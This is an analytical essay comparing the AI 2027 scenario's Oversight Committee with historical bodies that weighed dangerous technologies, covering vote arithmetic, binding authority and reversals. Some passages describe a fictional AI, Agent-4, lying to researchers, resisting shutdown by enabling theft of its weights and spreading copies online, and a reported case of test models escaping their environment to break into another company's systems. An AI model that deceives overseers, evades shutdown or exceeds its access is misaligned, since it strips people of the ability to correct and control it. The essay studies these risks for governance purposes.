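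The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. According to the project's *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, and most runs end with someone building superintelligence. But players start in the middle of a race that the group designed, and the page doesn't give the number of runs in which a committee voted on slowing down.

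### How unusual is a 6–4 vote?

None of the three real bodies divided as closely as the Oversight Committee. The Interim Committee recorded general agreement, the GAC was unanimous on the main question, and only four or five people in a large group at Asilomar were opposed. Bodies with formal authority do sometimes divide narrowly. The Supreme Court often splits 5–4, and the AEC's commissioners split 3–2 over the hydrogen bomb. Judges and commissioners make decisions, so their votes must be counted. Advisers have a reason to settle or hide their differences, because whoever receives divided advice can choose the side he prefers. The Oversight Committee has the power to decide, so it makes sense that it votes, but such a close result is less typical.

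Suppose the committee has ten members and each votes to slow down with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k votes to slow down is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of ten. If p is 0.5, the committee votes 6–4 in one direction or the other 41% of the time, so a 6–4 result would be ordinary if the members decided independently.

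Committee members don't vote independently, because they hear the same briefings and listen to each other. If ten members each had an independent 50% chance of voting to slow down, the chance of a 6–4 split would be 41%. Suppose instead that they all hear a persuasive briefing, equally likely to favor either side, that makes each member 80% likely to vote for the side it favors. Each member is still 50% likely overall to vote to slow down, but the chance of a 6–4 split falls to about 9%, and most votes are lopsided, as in the real cases.

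The two endings of AI 2027 differ by only two votes. If two of the six members who vote to continue change their minds, the committee slows down. If only one does, the vote is tied 5–5, and AI 2027 gives no rule for breaking a tie. It mentions that an "accelerationist faction" remains strong after the slowdown vote, but not who belongs to it or how its members voted. The table shows that a faction matters a great deal in a group this small. Its probabilities are illustrations, not estimates of how real officials would vote.

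| How the ten members vote | Slowing wins | 5–5 tie | Continuing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each favors slowing with probability 0.5 | 37.7% | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| Each favors slowing with probability 0.6 | 63.3% | 20.1% | 16.6% |
| Four always vote to continue, and the other six each favor slowing with probability 0.6 | 4.7% | 18.7% | 76.7% |
| Five always vote to continue, and the other five each favor slowing with probability 0.6 | 0% | 7.8% | 92.2% |

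If four members are committed to continuing, all six of the others have to vote to slow down. If each has a 60% chance of doing so independently, the chance that all six do is about 5%. With five committed members, a majority for slowing down is impossible. So if OpenBrain's leaders hold half the seats and all vote to continue, the government's members can at best force a tie, whatever they think of the briefing.

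The wording of the question could also decide the result. The committee has at least three options: stop using Agent-4, accept the chief executive's compromise, or carry on as before. Suppose four members want to stop, three want the compromise and three want no change. If the members who want no change prefer the compromise to stopping, the compromise beats stopping by 6–4. If the members who want to stop prefer the compromise to no change, it also beats no change by 7–3. The public would hear that the committee had voted 6–4 to continue, although seven of its ten members had wanted something to change. The chief executive could get this result by offering a middle option, without winning anyone over to his real opinion.

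A tie would presumably favor OpenBrain as well, since Agent-4 would keep running unless the committee acted. The government could have written the opposite rule into the contract that set up the committee, so that OpenBrain needed six votes to continue. If four members were committed to continuing and the other six each favored a slowdown with probability 0.6, that rule would raise the chance of a slowdown from 4.7% to 23.3%.

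## Whether each decision was binding

The General Advisory Committee (GAC) opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb 8–0, and three months later President Truman overruled it. The biologists around Paul Berg had no authority over anyone, yet other scientists did what they asked. What happened depended only partly on each body's legal power. It also depended on who received the advice and what they stood to lose by ignoring it.

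### The order to use the atomic bomb

The Interim Committee could only advise Stimson. Galison and Bernstein point out that he set it up mainly for postwar atomic policy. Stimson in turn advised Truman, who could give orders to the Army as commander in chief.

Truman heard the committee's recommendation before Stimson brought it to him on June 6. Byrnes, the president's representative on the committee, later recalled going to the White House straight after the June 1 meeting. Truman said he was reluctant but could think of no alternative. He and Stimson also discussed how to handle the Soviets when they met on June 6. According to *The Interim Committee Report*, they agreed that Truman would stall if anyone raised atomic weapons at the coming conference in Berlin.

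A common view, supported by good evidence, is that the committee merely ratified a course already set. The Army Air Forces had formed a special bomber unit to drop the bomb in December 1944, and its first men reached the Pacific island of Tinian in May 1945. A separate Target Committee of officers and scientists had been choosing cities since April. Groves later described Truman's part as noninterference, a decision not to upset the existing plans.

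We can test this view against the committee's one specific piece of advice, which was to bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. On May 28 the Target Committee had already decided to aim the first bomb at the center of a city and to disregard the industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges. At Hiroshima the crew aimed at a bridge near the center. The planners kept their own target, and the committee's general approval didn't oblige them to change it.

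Stimson still had the authority to change the plan, and he struck Kyoto from the target list because of its importance to Japanese culture. Groves objected repeatedly, but Truman backed Stimson. General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, issued the final order on July 25. It authorized the first attack after about August 3 and further attacks as soon as more bombs were ready, so the Army needed no new decision to bomb Nagasaki.

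The Interim Committee seems to have ratified an existing plan, but that plan did not bind Truman and Stimson. They could have stopped the attack but did not want to. A unanimous objection from the committee might have made them hesitate, especially since Byrnes, one of its members, was about to become secretary of state, but they could have ignored it.

The committee had no more control over postwar law. Its lawyers drafted a bill on atomic energy, and many scientists opposed it because they thought it gave the military too much influence. Congress passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the GAC.

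### From the GAC to Truman

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the General Advisory Committee (GAC) advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on scientific and technical questions about materials, production and research, but had no veto. The AEC could develop and make atomic weapons only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The GAC therefore had to persuade the AEC's five commissioners and then Truman before anyone had to act on its advice.

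The commissioners sent the question to Truman in November 1949, and *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) gave him their reasons. They ordinarily took full responsibility for new weapons after consulting the Defense Department, but they thought this one was too destructive, and the decision too consequential, for them to decide alone. They also expected Congress to press for a decision. Senator Brien McMahon planned to call a special meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy within weeks, and some of its members had returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos eager to start a program immediately.

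The commissioners had split 3–2, but their positions were closer than that count suggests. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super "at this time." Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first. If that failed or seemed impossible to try soon, they favored building the weapon, provided the Defense Department agreed. Strauss soon urged Truman in a separate letter to go ahead.

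The GAC's advice lost some of its force before it reached the president. Lilienthal attached the GAC's report, but the commissioners' summary described the six-member majority as supporting a presidential statement that the Super did not seem consistent with peace or security "at this time." Those six had wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. In his accompanying statement, Lilienthal wrote that six members had recommended against an intensive program, though all eight had opposed one. He agreed with the GAC, so the error was probably due to haste. But a president who skipped the attached report could easily have missed how united the scientists were.

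Truman then also asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal for advice. Johnson was for the Super and Lilienthal against it, so the group's recommendation depended on Acheson. The three met only twice, on December 22 and January 31, because Johnson and Lilienthal argued so bitterly the first time that Acheson preferred to deal with them separately. In January Johnson bypassed the other two and sent Truman a paper by the Joint Chiefs in favor of the weapon. Truman said the paper made a lot of sense.

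By January 31, 1950, Acheson had a recommendation that all three would sign, though Lilienthal had strong reservations. It called for the AEC to find out whether the weapon was feasible while the State and Defense departments reviewed national policy as a whole. The three took the recommendation to the White House that day, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Gordon Arneson, who had been the Interim Committee's secretary and was by then an aide to Acheson, later wrote that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, they said yes, and he replied that in that case there was no choice.

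Lilienthal's diary gives a different emphasis. Truman told him that a calm review might have been possible if a senator had not mentioned the weapon on television in November, but that there had since been so much talk in Congress that he had no real alternative. In public that day, Truman said only that he had a responsibility to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor, and that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

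A clearer summary of the GAC's report probably wouldn't have changed Truman's mind. He cared about whether the Soviets could build a Super and how Congress would react if he refused. The GAC's answer to the first worry was that America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation even against a Soviet Super, but nobody mentions this in either account of the meeting. It had no answer to the worry about Congress, which a panel of scientists meeting in secret had no way to win over.

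### How a voluntary pause held

Nobody could fine or dismiss a scientist for ignoring the Berg group's letter of July 1974. The National Academy of Sciences had endorsed the letter, but the academy advises the government and has no regulatory power.

The letter relied on scientists watching each other. Roy Curtiss, for example, pledged in a 16-page memo to stop the experiments, and sent hundreds of copies to molecular biologists around the world. After that, he could hardly have resumed the work without other biologists noticing.

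Peer pressure had already failed in a similar case. Andrew Lewis, the government virologist, had persuaded the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of them signed the agreement and then did not follow it, though they had promised more than anyone promised Berg and had done so in writing. But their agreements covered how they handled samples inside their own laboratories, where Lewis couldn't see them. Violations of the 1974 pause would have been easier to detect, because it covered a few conspicuous experiments and a scientist who did one would eventually want to publish it.

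This difference mattered more after Asilomar, because the new rules covered which rooms, bacteria and precautions scientists used in their everyday laboratory work. Scientists could break such rules for years without anyone outside finding out, so peer pressure alone would probably have become less effective over time.

The NIH advisory committee that the Berg group had asked for first met on February 28, 1975, the day after the conference ended. It adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so a version of the statement applied to Stanley Cohen's laboratory a day after he had protested about the unseen wording. The academy did not approve the organizers' final report until May 20.

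The formal guidelines of June 1976, which Fredrickson issued as director of the NIH, strengthened the link to funding. Scientists had to follow them as a condition of their grants, and their institutions had to set up committees to review the work. Under later versions, if one scientist broke the rules, the NIH could also cut off money for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution, which gave universities a good reason to police their own staff.

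The NIH used this power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 he tried gene therapy on two patients, in Israel and Italy, without his university's approval, and he lost several federal grants. American rules had little legal force abroad, but Cline still depended on American money.

Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the NIH guidelines, though most said they would follow them. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. Elsewhere, they were strongest where the NIH paid for the work.

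### What the Oversight Committee controls

The Oversight Committee is the only one of the four bodies that can carry out its own decision. In AI 2027, its authority comes from OpenBrain's 2026 contract with the Defense Department, which avoids most of the usual purchasing rules. An amendment to that contract gives the committee joint control of OpenBrain, but not of the other American companies or DeepCent.

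OpenBrain accepts this because it needs the White House. Its leaders think the executive branch is basically the only part of the government that could stop them. AI 2027 explains in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president to do so. The White House can also do the company favors, such as blocking state laws or slowing its competitors.

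After the slowdown vote, the committee changes the AI's Spec so that orders the committee formally approves outrank orders from any single leader of the project. In 1945 the Interim Committee's advice had to go through Stimson, Truman and several generals before it reached an aircrew, and any of them could have objected. An AI that reliably obeys the Spec would carry out the committee's orders without those intermediaries. This makes the committee's decisions easier to enforce, but much more dangerous if the committee is wrong.

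The committee still doesn't decide everything. In February 2028, Safer-3, one of the more transparent systems that replace Agent-4, describes three broad strategies toward China: hold back and lose the race, race as hard as possible, or negotiate. The president consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses to race. On this question, the largest one, the committee only advises, much as the GAC did.

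The Oversight Committee's control of Agent-4 also depends on Agent-4 not resisting. By September 2027, the AI runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily business. When researchers cut off its shared memory and later shut it down, it lies to them but doesn't fight back, though it does in a later version of the scenario.

### A shutdown ordered by the president

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and there is no Oversight Committee when the memo leaks. The president orders Agent-4 and the best model from a rival company, Elaris Labs, to test each other under Department of Energy supervision. The results are ambiguous, but the White House decides it cannot let an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" keep running. The president orders OpenBrain to shut down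 every copy.

This president finds it easier to say no than the Oversight Committee does, because he can stop OpenBrain without stopping American AI. Elaris keeps running its own model under strict controls. He then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee only after that. As in 1945 and 1950, the president makes the big decision, and a committee works on what follows.

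The president's order comes too late, because Agent-4 expected trouble and had used its position in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In November Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet, so that any government with enough chips can run it. OpenBrain obeys the president in full, but the copies keep running. Agent-4's escape is speculation, but any order of this kind has a real limit, because a company can shut down only the copies it controls.

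### A board that must vote to continue

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a much stronger body than the Oversight Committee. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the AGI project's main decisions. The proposal assumes that the American government has taken over AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should.

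The board would vote before and after a model's main training, before the project used the model internally, and before anyone gave it more access or computing power. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead was safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If the teams couldn't make the case because the science wasn't good enough, the project would wait.

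If the ten committee members in AI 2027 had needed a two-thirds majority, or seven votes, to keep using Agent-4, the 6–4 vote to continue would have failed. In the earlier example, where four members are committed to continuing and the other six are each 60% likely to favor slowing down, this rule would raise the chance of a slowdown from 4.7% to about 54%.

The drawback is that any four members could block the project, for good or bad reasons. If they feared losing to China less than the others did, or disliked the project's director, their six colleagues could not overrule them. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce the problem by using simple majorities for lower-risk decisions that are easy to reverse.

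Others could stop the work faster. Under the proposal, even a junior researcher could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide when to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt. Because the data centers would have no outside connection, he would have to send the order through a designated person on site. That person would stay away from the model while on duty so that it could not talk them out of obeying.

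OpenBrain's researchers have nothing like this and depend on a leak. But the board would have authority over only one government project, so it could not bind China or a private company outside the project.

### Who could order a slowdown at the end of 2026

Congress has not created such a board, so most of the formal power to stop work at American AI companies lies within the companies themselves. The closest real counterpart to the Oversight Committee is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must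 consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, not what shareholders stand to gain.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, described its power more mildly, telling Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, he later testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for information had delayed other models. The coalition also reports that Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The committee therefore has real power to delay releases, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company would respond to a long and expensive delay.

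Control over releases might not help against an AI like Agent-4, which does its damage inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees development as well as release, but the company has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee had known about earlier escapes, and it found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff.

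That summer, OpenAI paused part of the training and testing of its Astra model as the model approached what the company calls a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, includes a commitment to stop further development at that level in some areas. But according to Not For Private Gain, the commitment is missing from the narrower document OpenAI wrote to comply with a California safety law, which is the one the state can penalize it for breaking.

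Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Its trustees, whose job is to keep the company to its public mission, choose four of the seven directors. They can replace directors, but to get a slowdown they would have to find some willing to order one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), explains that these votes let the founders elect the other three directors. A committee of the board can also refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to a staff vote. If the staff sided with the committee, only three of the seven directors would be the trust's own choices.

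Before the shares went on sale, one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive could break ties, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The vacancy meant that if the six sitting directors had split evenly over a slowdown, the chief executive would have decided. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can also stop company decisions. That would make it considerably stronger, but loops noted in October that the trust agreement was not public, so it was hard to say which decisions this power covered.

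A board can also have clear legal power to make a decision and still see it reversed. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. In AI 2027, the White House gives up on replacing OpenBrain's chief executive for much the same reason.

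The federal government showed in 2026 that it could interrupt a release. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These episodes support the view in AI 2027 that the executive branch can act faster than Congress. But export controls limit who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for stopping a company from using its own model for research.

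The president might try to use the Defense Production Act, as he does in both scenarios. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act may let him direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a leading model, but warns that this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Truman ran into a similar limit when he seized private steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do it. He had been able to direct the AEC to work on the hydrogen bomb because it was a government agency that controlled the laboratories and the nuclear material.

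The European Union has clearer legal powers over a narrower set of activities. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, demand that the company reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenBrain could argue that the Act didn't cover its work on Agent-4.

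None of these bodies could slow all the leading companies at once, and many employees at those companies think someone should be able to. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier," including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Nolan, the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

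The Berg group's letter was bolder because its signers promised to stop at once, but stopping was also easier for them. They had only a few experiments to give up, and a handful of public funders supported most of the field. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who can take their money to a rival if one company slows down. Companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust suits.

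The closest thing AI companies have to a common funder may be their chip suppliers. In AI 2027, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. A government that controlled where those chips went would have some of the leverage over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists, but little control over chips already in use.

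## Which decisions were later reversed, how fast and by whom

A decision about a dangerous technology can be undone when someone with more authority overrules it, when the people who made it learn something and change their minds, or when events leave them with nothing to decide. All three happened to the General Advisory Committee (GAC) in the three years between its report against the hydrogen bomb in October 1949 and the first full test in November 1952.

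Other decisions lasted anywhere from four days to two and a half years.

| Decision | Who changed it, and how | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Army order to drop atomic bombs as they became ready, July 25, 1945 | Truman required his own approval for any more, August 10 | 16 days |
| GAC's advice against a crash program, October 30, 1949 | Truman overruled it, January 31, 1950 | 93 days |
| Berg group's pause, July 26, 1974 | The Asilomar conference ended it, February 27, 1975 | 7 months |
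| First federal rules on recombinant DNA, June 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) relaxed them, January 1979 | 2½ years |
| Biosecurity board's advice to withhold details of two flu papers, December 20, 2011 | The same board recommended publication, March 30, 2012 | 101 days |
| OpenAI directors' dismissal of Sam Altman, November 17, 2023 | Staff and investors forced his return, November 21 | 4 days |
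| Slowdown vote in AI 2027, October 2027 | The president chose to race, February 2028 | 4 months |

### How the GAC's opposition ended

When Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, he had not decided how fast to go. The next day, according to Galison and Bernstein, he learned that Klaus Fuchs had been spying for the Soviet Union. On March 10 he secretly approved preparations to produce the weapon, although nobody yet knew how to make one work. Public opinion was moving the other way. Americans were almost evenly divided at the end of January, but by March 68% wanted to seek international control before going ahead, even though most expected the attempt to fail.

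In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the deuterium in the planned hydrogen bomb would not keep burning. The design also needed far more tritium than expected. Gordon Dean, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told Congress that the country might have to forgo 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs to build one hydrogen bomb.

This would have been a natural time to reconsider, but the Korean War had begun in June, and supporters of the bomb distrusted the people who brought the bad news. When a panel led by Oppenheimer advised that the weapon was unlikely within five years, Lewis Strauss, a former AEC commissioner, told Dean that Oppenheimer was sabotaging the program. The panel had good reason to doubt the old design, but Oppenheimer had already opposed the weapon on moral grounds, so his technical warning sounded like the same objection.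 Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* later reported evidence of further delay after Truman's order.

On March 9, 1951, Edward Teller and Ulam proposed using X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel to a very high density, whereas the old design had relied on the bomb's heat to ignite it. Nuclei collide more often when they are closer together, so more of the fuel can fuse before it cools or flies apart. Less than a month later, Teller had a bomb of this type on paper. In June he insisted on a chance to speak and presented it in Princeton to the AEC's commissioners and five members of the GAC. He recalled that Oppenheimer supported it warmly.

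The new design removed much of the doubt about whether a hydrogen bomb would work, but that was only one of the GAC's objections. The majority had objected mainly that the weapon was too destructive, and a working design made that concern more pressing. A better reason to switch sides was that the Soviets might find the same design. Hans Bethe, who had campaigned against the bomb in 1950, had said he would help if the Soviets seemed likely to get it first, and he now joined the work. Rabi advised a design group at Princeton. Fermi had started helping in 1950, before the breakthrough, so the new design can't explain why he changed sides.

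At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer gave a less flattering explanation, saying that when people see something "technically sweet," they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded.

Oppenheimer also denied that he had changed his mind as much as it seemed. The annex he signed in 1949 said that a superbomb should never be produced. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg 2002) reprints the exchange in which Roger Robb, the government's lawyer, asked him what "never" meant. Oppenheimer replied that he hadn't written those words and had meant the world would be better without hydrogen bombs. He added that the members had later told the AEC that theirs "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition." This was convenient to say at a hearing about his loyalty, and it is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the annex.

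But these scientists had changed sides before. In June 1945 the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel put the hydrogen bomb first among the projects it recommended. That September, after Hiroshima, the same four men opposed it and said they would rather lose a war than win one by using it. By 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer reluctantly agreed. Both opposed it in October 1949. Galison and Bernstein connect these shifts to events that affected most of the physicists at once, including the bombing of Japan, the failure of talks on international control and the Soviet test. The GAC's 8–0 vote that autumn was a poor guide to what its members would think two years later.

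### Two attempts to delay the first test

In late spring 1952, Secretary of State Dean Acheson set up a panel on arms control whose members included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. To Acheson's surprise, the panel objected to the first full hydrogen bomb test, planned for that autumn. The members argued that nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and that the United States still had a chance to agree with the Soviets on a ban before the first test.

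They found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the bomb. Henry Smyth, one of the three AEC commissioners who had advised against it in 1949, was now suggesting ways to use the test for psychological effect.

Truman wanted a much shorter delay, until after the November 4 election, to keep the hydrogen bomb out of the campaign. AEC advisers concluded that even a brief postponement would be too wasteful, and the device exploded on November 1. Truman could presumably have insisted, but ships, instruments and thousands of people were already in place in the Pacific, and each day of waiting would have been visibly wasteful.

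By the time of the test, the GAC's best-known critics of the bomb had also left the committee. Fermi, Rowe and Seaborg left in 1950, when their terms ended. Several scientists then wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer, and he replaced Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge when their terms ended in the summer of 1952. After their last meeting, Conant wrote in his diary that he was through with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad."

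### Bard's memo and the third atomic bomb

The Interim Committee reversed its own advice on one matter in about three weeks. At the start of June 1945, it advised telling the Soviets nothing about the atomic bomb until the United States had used it. On June 21, it advised Truman to mention the weapon at Potsdam, and he did so on July 24 in a vague remark to Stalin.

The committee never changed its advice about how to use the bomb, but one member, Ralph Bard, changed his mind. On June 27 he wrote a memo arguing that Japan should have some warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. He thought America's position as a humanitarian nation called for it, and he suspected the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China, tell them about the bomb and the Soviet Union's position, and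 pass on whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the emperor.

Hiroshima was still 40 days away, but the committee had already given its advice, and Bard was about to leave the government. George Harrison passed Bard's memo to Stimson the next day. On July 26 the Potsdam Declaration did threaten Japan with "prompt and utter destruction," but it mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor. Stimson had already been working on such a warning, so the memo probably had little effect on it.

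Truman made a more important change after both bombings. The Army's July order had let commanders drop more bombs as soon as they were ready. On August 10, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that the next one would be ready in about a week. General Marshall replied that nobody could drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that day that he had stopped the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

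On August 10, Truman required the Army to get an order from him before dropping another atomic bomb. Until then, it would have attacked another city unless someone stopped it. He needed no committee to make this change, and Japan had made it easier that morning by offering to surrender if the emperor could stay. Truman had not ruled out a third bomb, and ordinary bombing continued. Japan surrendered on August 14, so he never had to decide whether to use one.

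The Scientific Panel also had second thoughts. In a letter to Stimson after the bombings, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the four physicists wrote that they could propose no effective military defense against atomic weapons and that national safety could come only from "making future wars impossible." They now shared the Franck Report's main worry, but too late to affect how the United States first used the bomb.

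### How evidence relaxed the DNA rules

The biologists' pause ended roughly on schedule, and not because anyone had shown that the experiments were safe. Precautions took its place.

Those precautions were much harder to remove. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the NIH guidelines of 1976 set four levels of physical protection, from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. They also set three levels for the bacteria. EK1 was K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a weakened version, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to test the weakened strain by feeding it to animals.

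Politicians at first wanted stricter rules. Fredrickson, who defended the guidelines as director of the NIH, describes angry hearings, town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more hazardous experiments in July 1976. It let them resume the following February, after a panel of residents studied the question and recommended extra precautions. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

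In June 1977 about 50 scientists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether E. coli K-12 could cause an epidemic. Many were infectious disease specialists, a group Ephraim Anderson had found missing from his panel at Asilomar. K-12 had been grown in laboratories since the 1920s and survived poorly in the human gut. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium needs several abilities at once, including attaching to the gut wall, resisting the body's defenses and spreading to other people. Researchers had already deliberately given K-12 genes for some of these abilities without making it dangerous.

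Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that adding DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. That conclusion covered only epidemics. A bacterium that never spread could still hurt a laboratory worker who swallowed it, for example by producing a hormone in the gut, and K-12 might also pass its new genes to hardier bacteria. Some participants objected afterward that the meeting had not settled these questions.

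Other research made these dangers look smaller too. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that a cell must cut out of its working copy of the gene before it can make the right protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA often couldn't use it.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH also led the direct test that the Berg group's pause had delayed. Their team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into weakened K-12 bacteria. Feeding the bacteria to mice did not infect them. Injecting some versions of the bacteria could infect mice, but those bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

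The NIH issued relaxed rules at the end of 1978, and they took effect in January 1979, nearly four years after Asilomar. The new rules exempted some experiments and lowered the required protection for many others. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, also insisted on more public members for the committee that advised the NIH on the rules.

The strict rules stayed in place for a long time against a danger that turned out to be small. They probably slowed some laboratories more than necessary, though nobody could have known that in 1975. Research continued throughout, and the guidelines included a way to amend them as experience grew. Berg later thought that the early caution had contributed to the technology's success.

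### The board that changed its mind about flu research

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on biological research that someone could misuse, reversed itself much faster. In 2011 it reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which seldom infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In advice made public on December 20, the board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

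On March 30, 2012, the board recommended publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12–6 for Fouchier's. By then the members had heard from both researchers. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, contrary to what many people had assumed. The board had also heard that the results could help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses.

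But learning more about the virus was only one reason the members changed their minds. The government had also found no practical way to share the missing details with only the scientists who needed them, so it might have been unable to follow the original advice. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that the organizers had arranged the meeting to favor publication. If he was right, the briefing may have influenced the vote as much as the evidence did.

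Flu researchers had meanwhile paused this kind of experiment themselves. In January 2012 they promised to stop for 60 days, but didn't declare the pause over until a year later. A voluntary pause can outlast its deadline, at least when researchers in a small field want to show the public that they are being careful.

### Decisions undone by staff and competitors

Four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within a few days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors.

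The directors reversed their own decision to dismiss Altman after learning that the company might collapse without him. They relied on employees to carry out their orders and couldn't easily enforce one that nearly all of them rejected. Nobody with more authority had overruled the directors, and they gave no sign of having learned anything new about Altman's candor. The law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

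A staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023 should be less of a problem for the Oversight Committee in AI 2027. By October 2027 Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research, so the company needs its human employees less than OpenAI did. But this also makes a slowdown harder to carry out, because OpenBrain might have to shut down the AI it depends on most.

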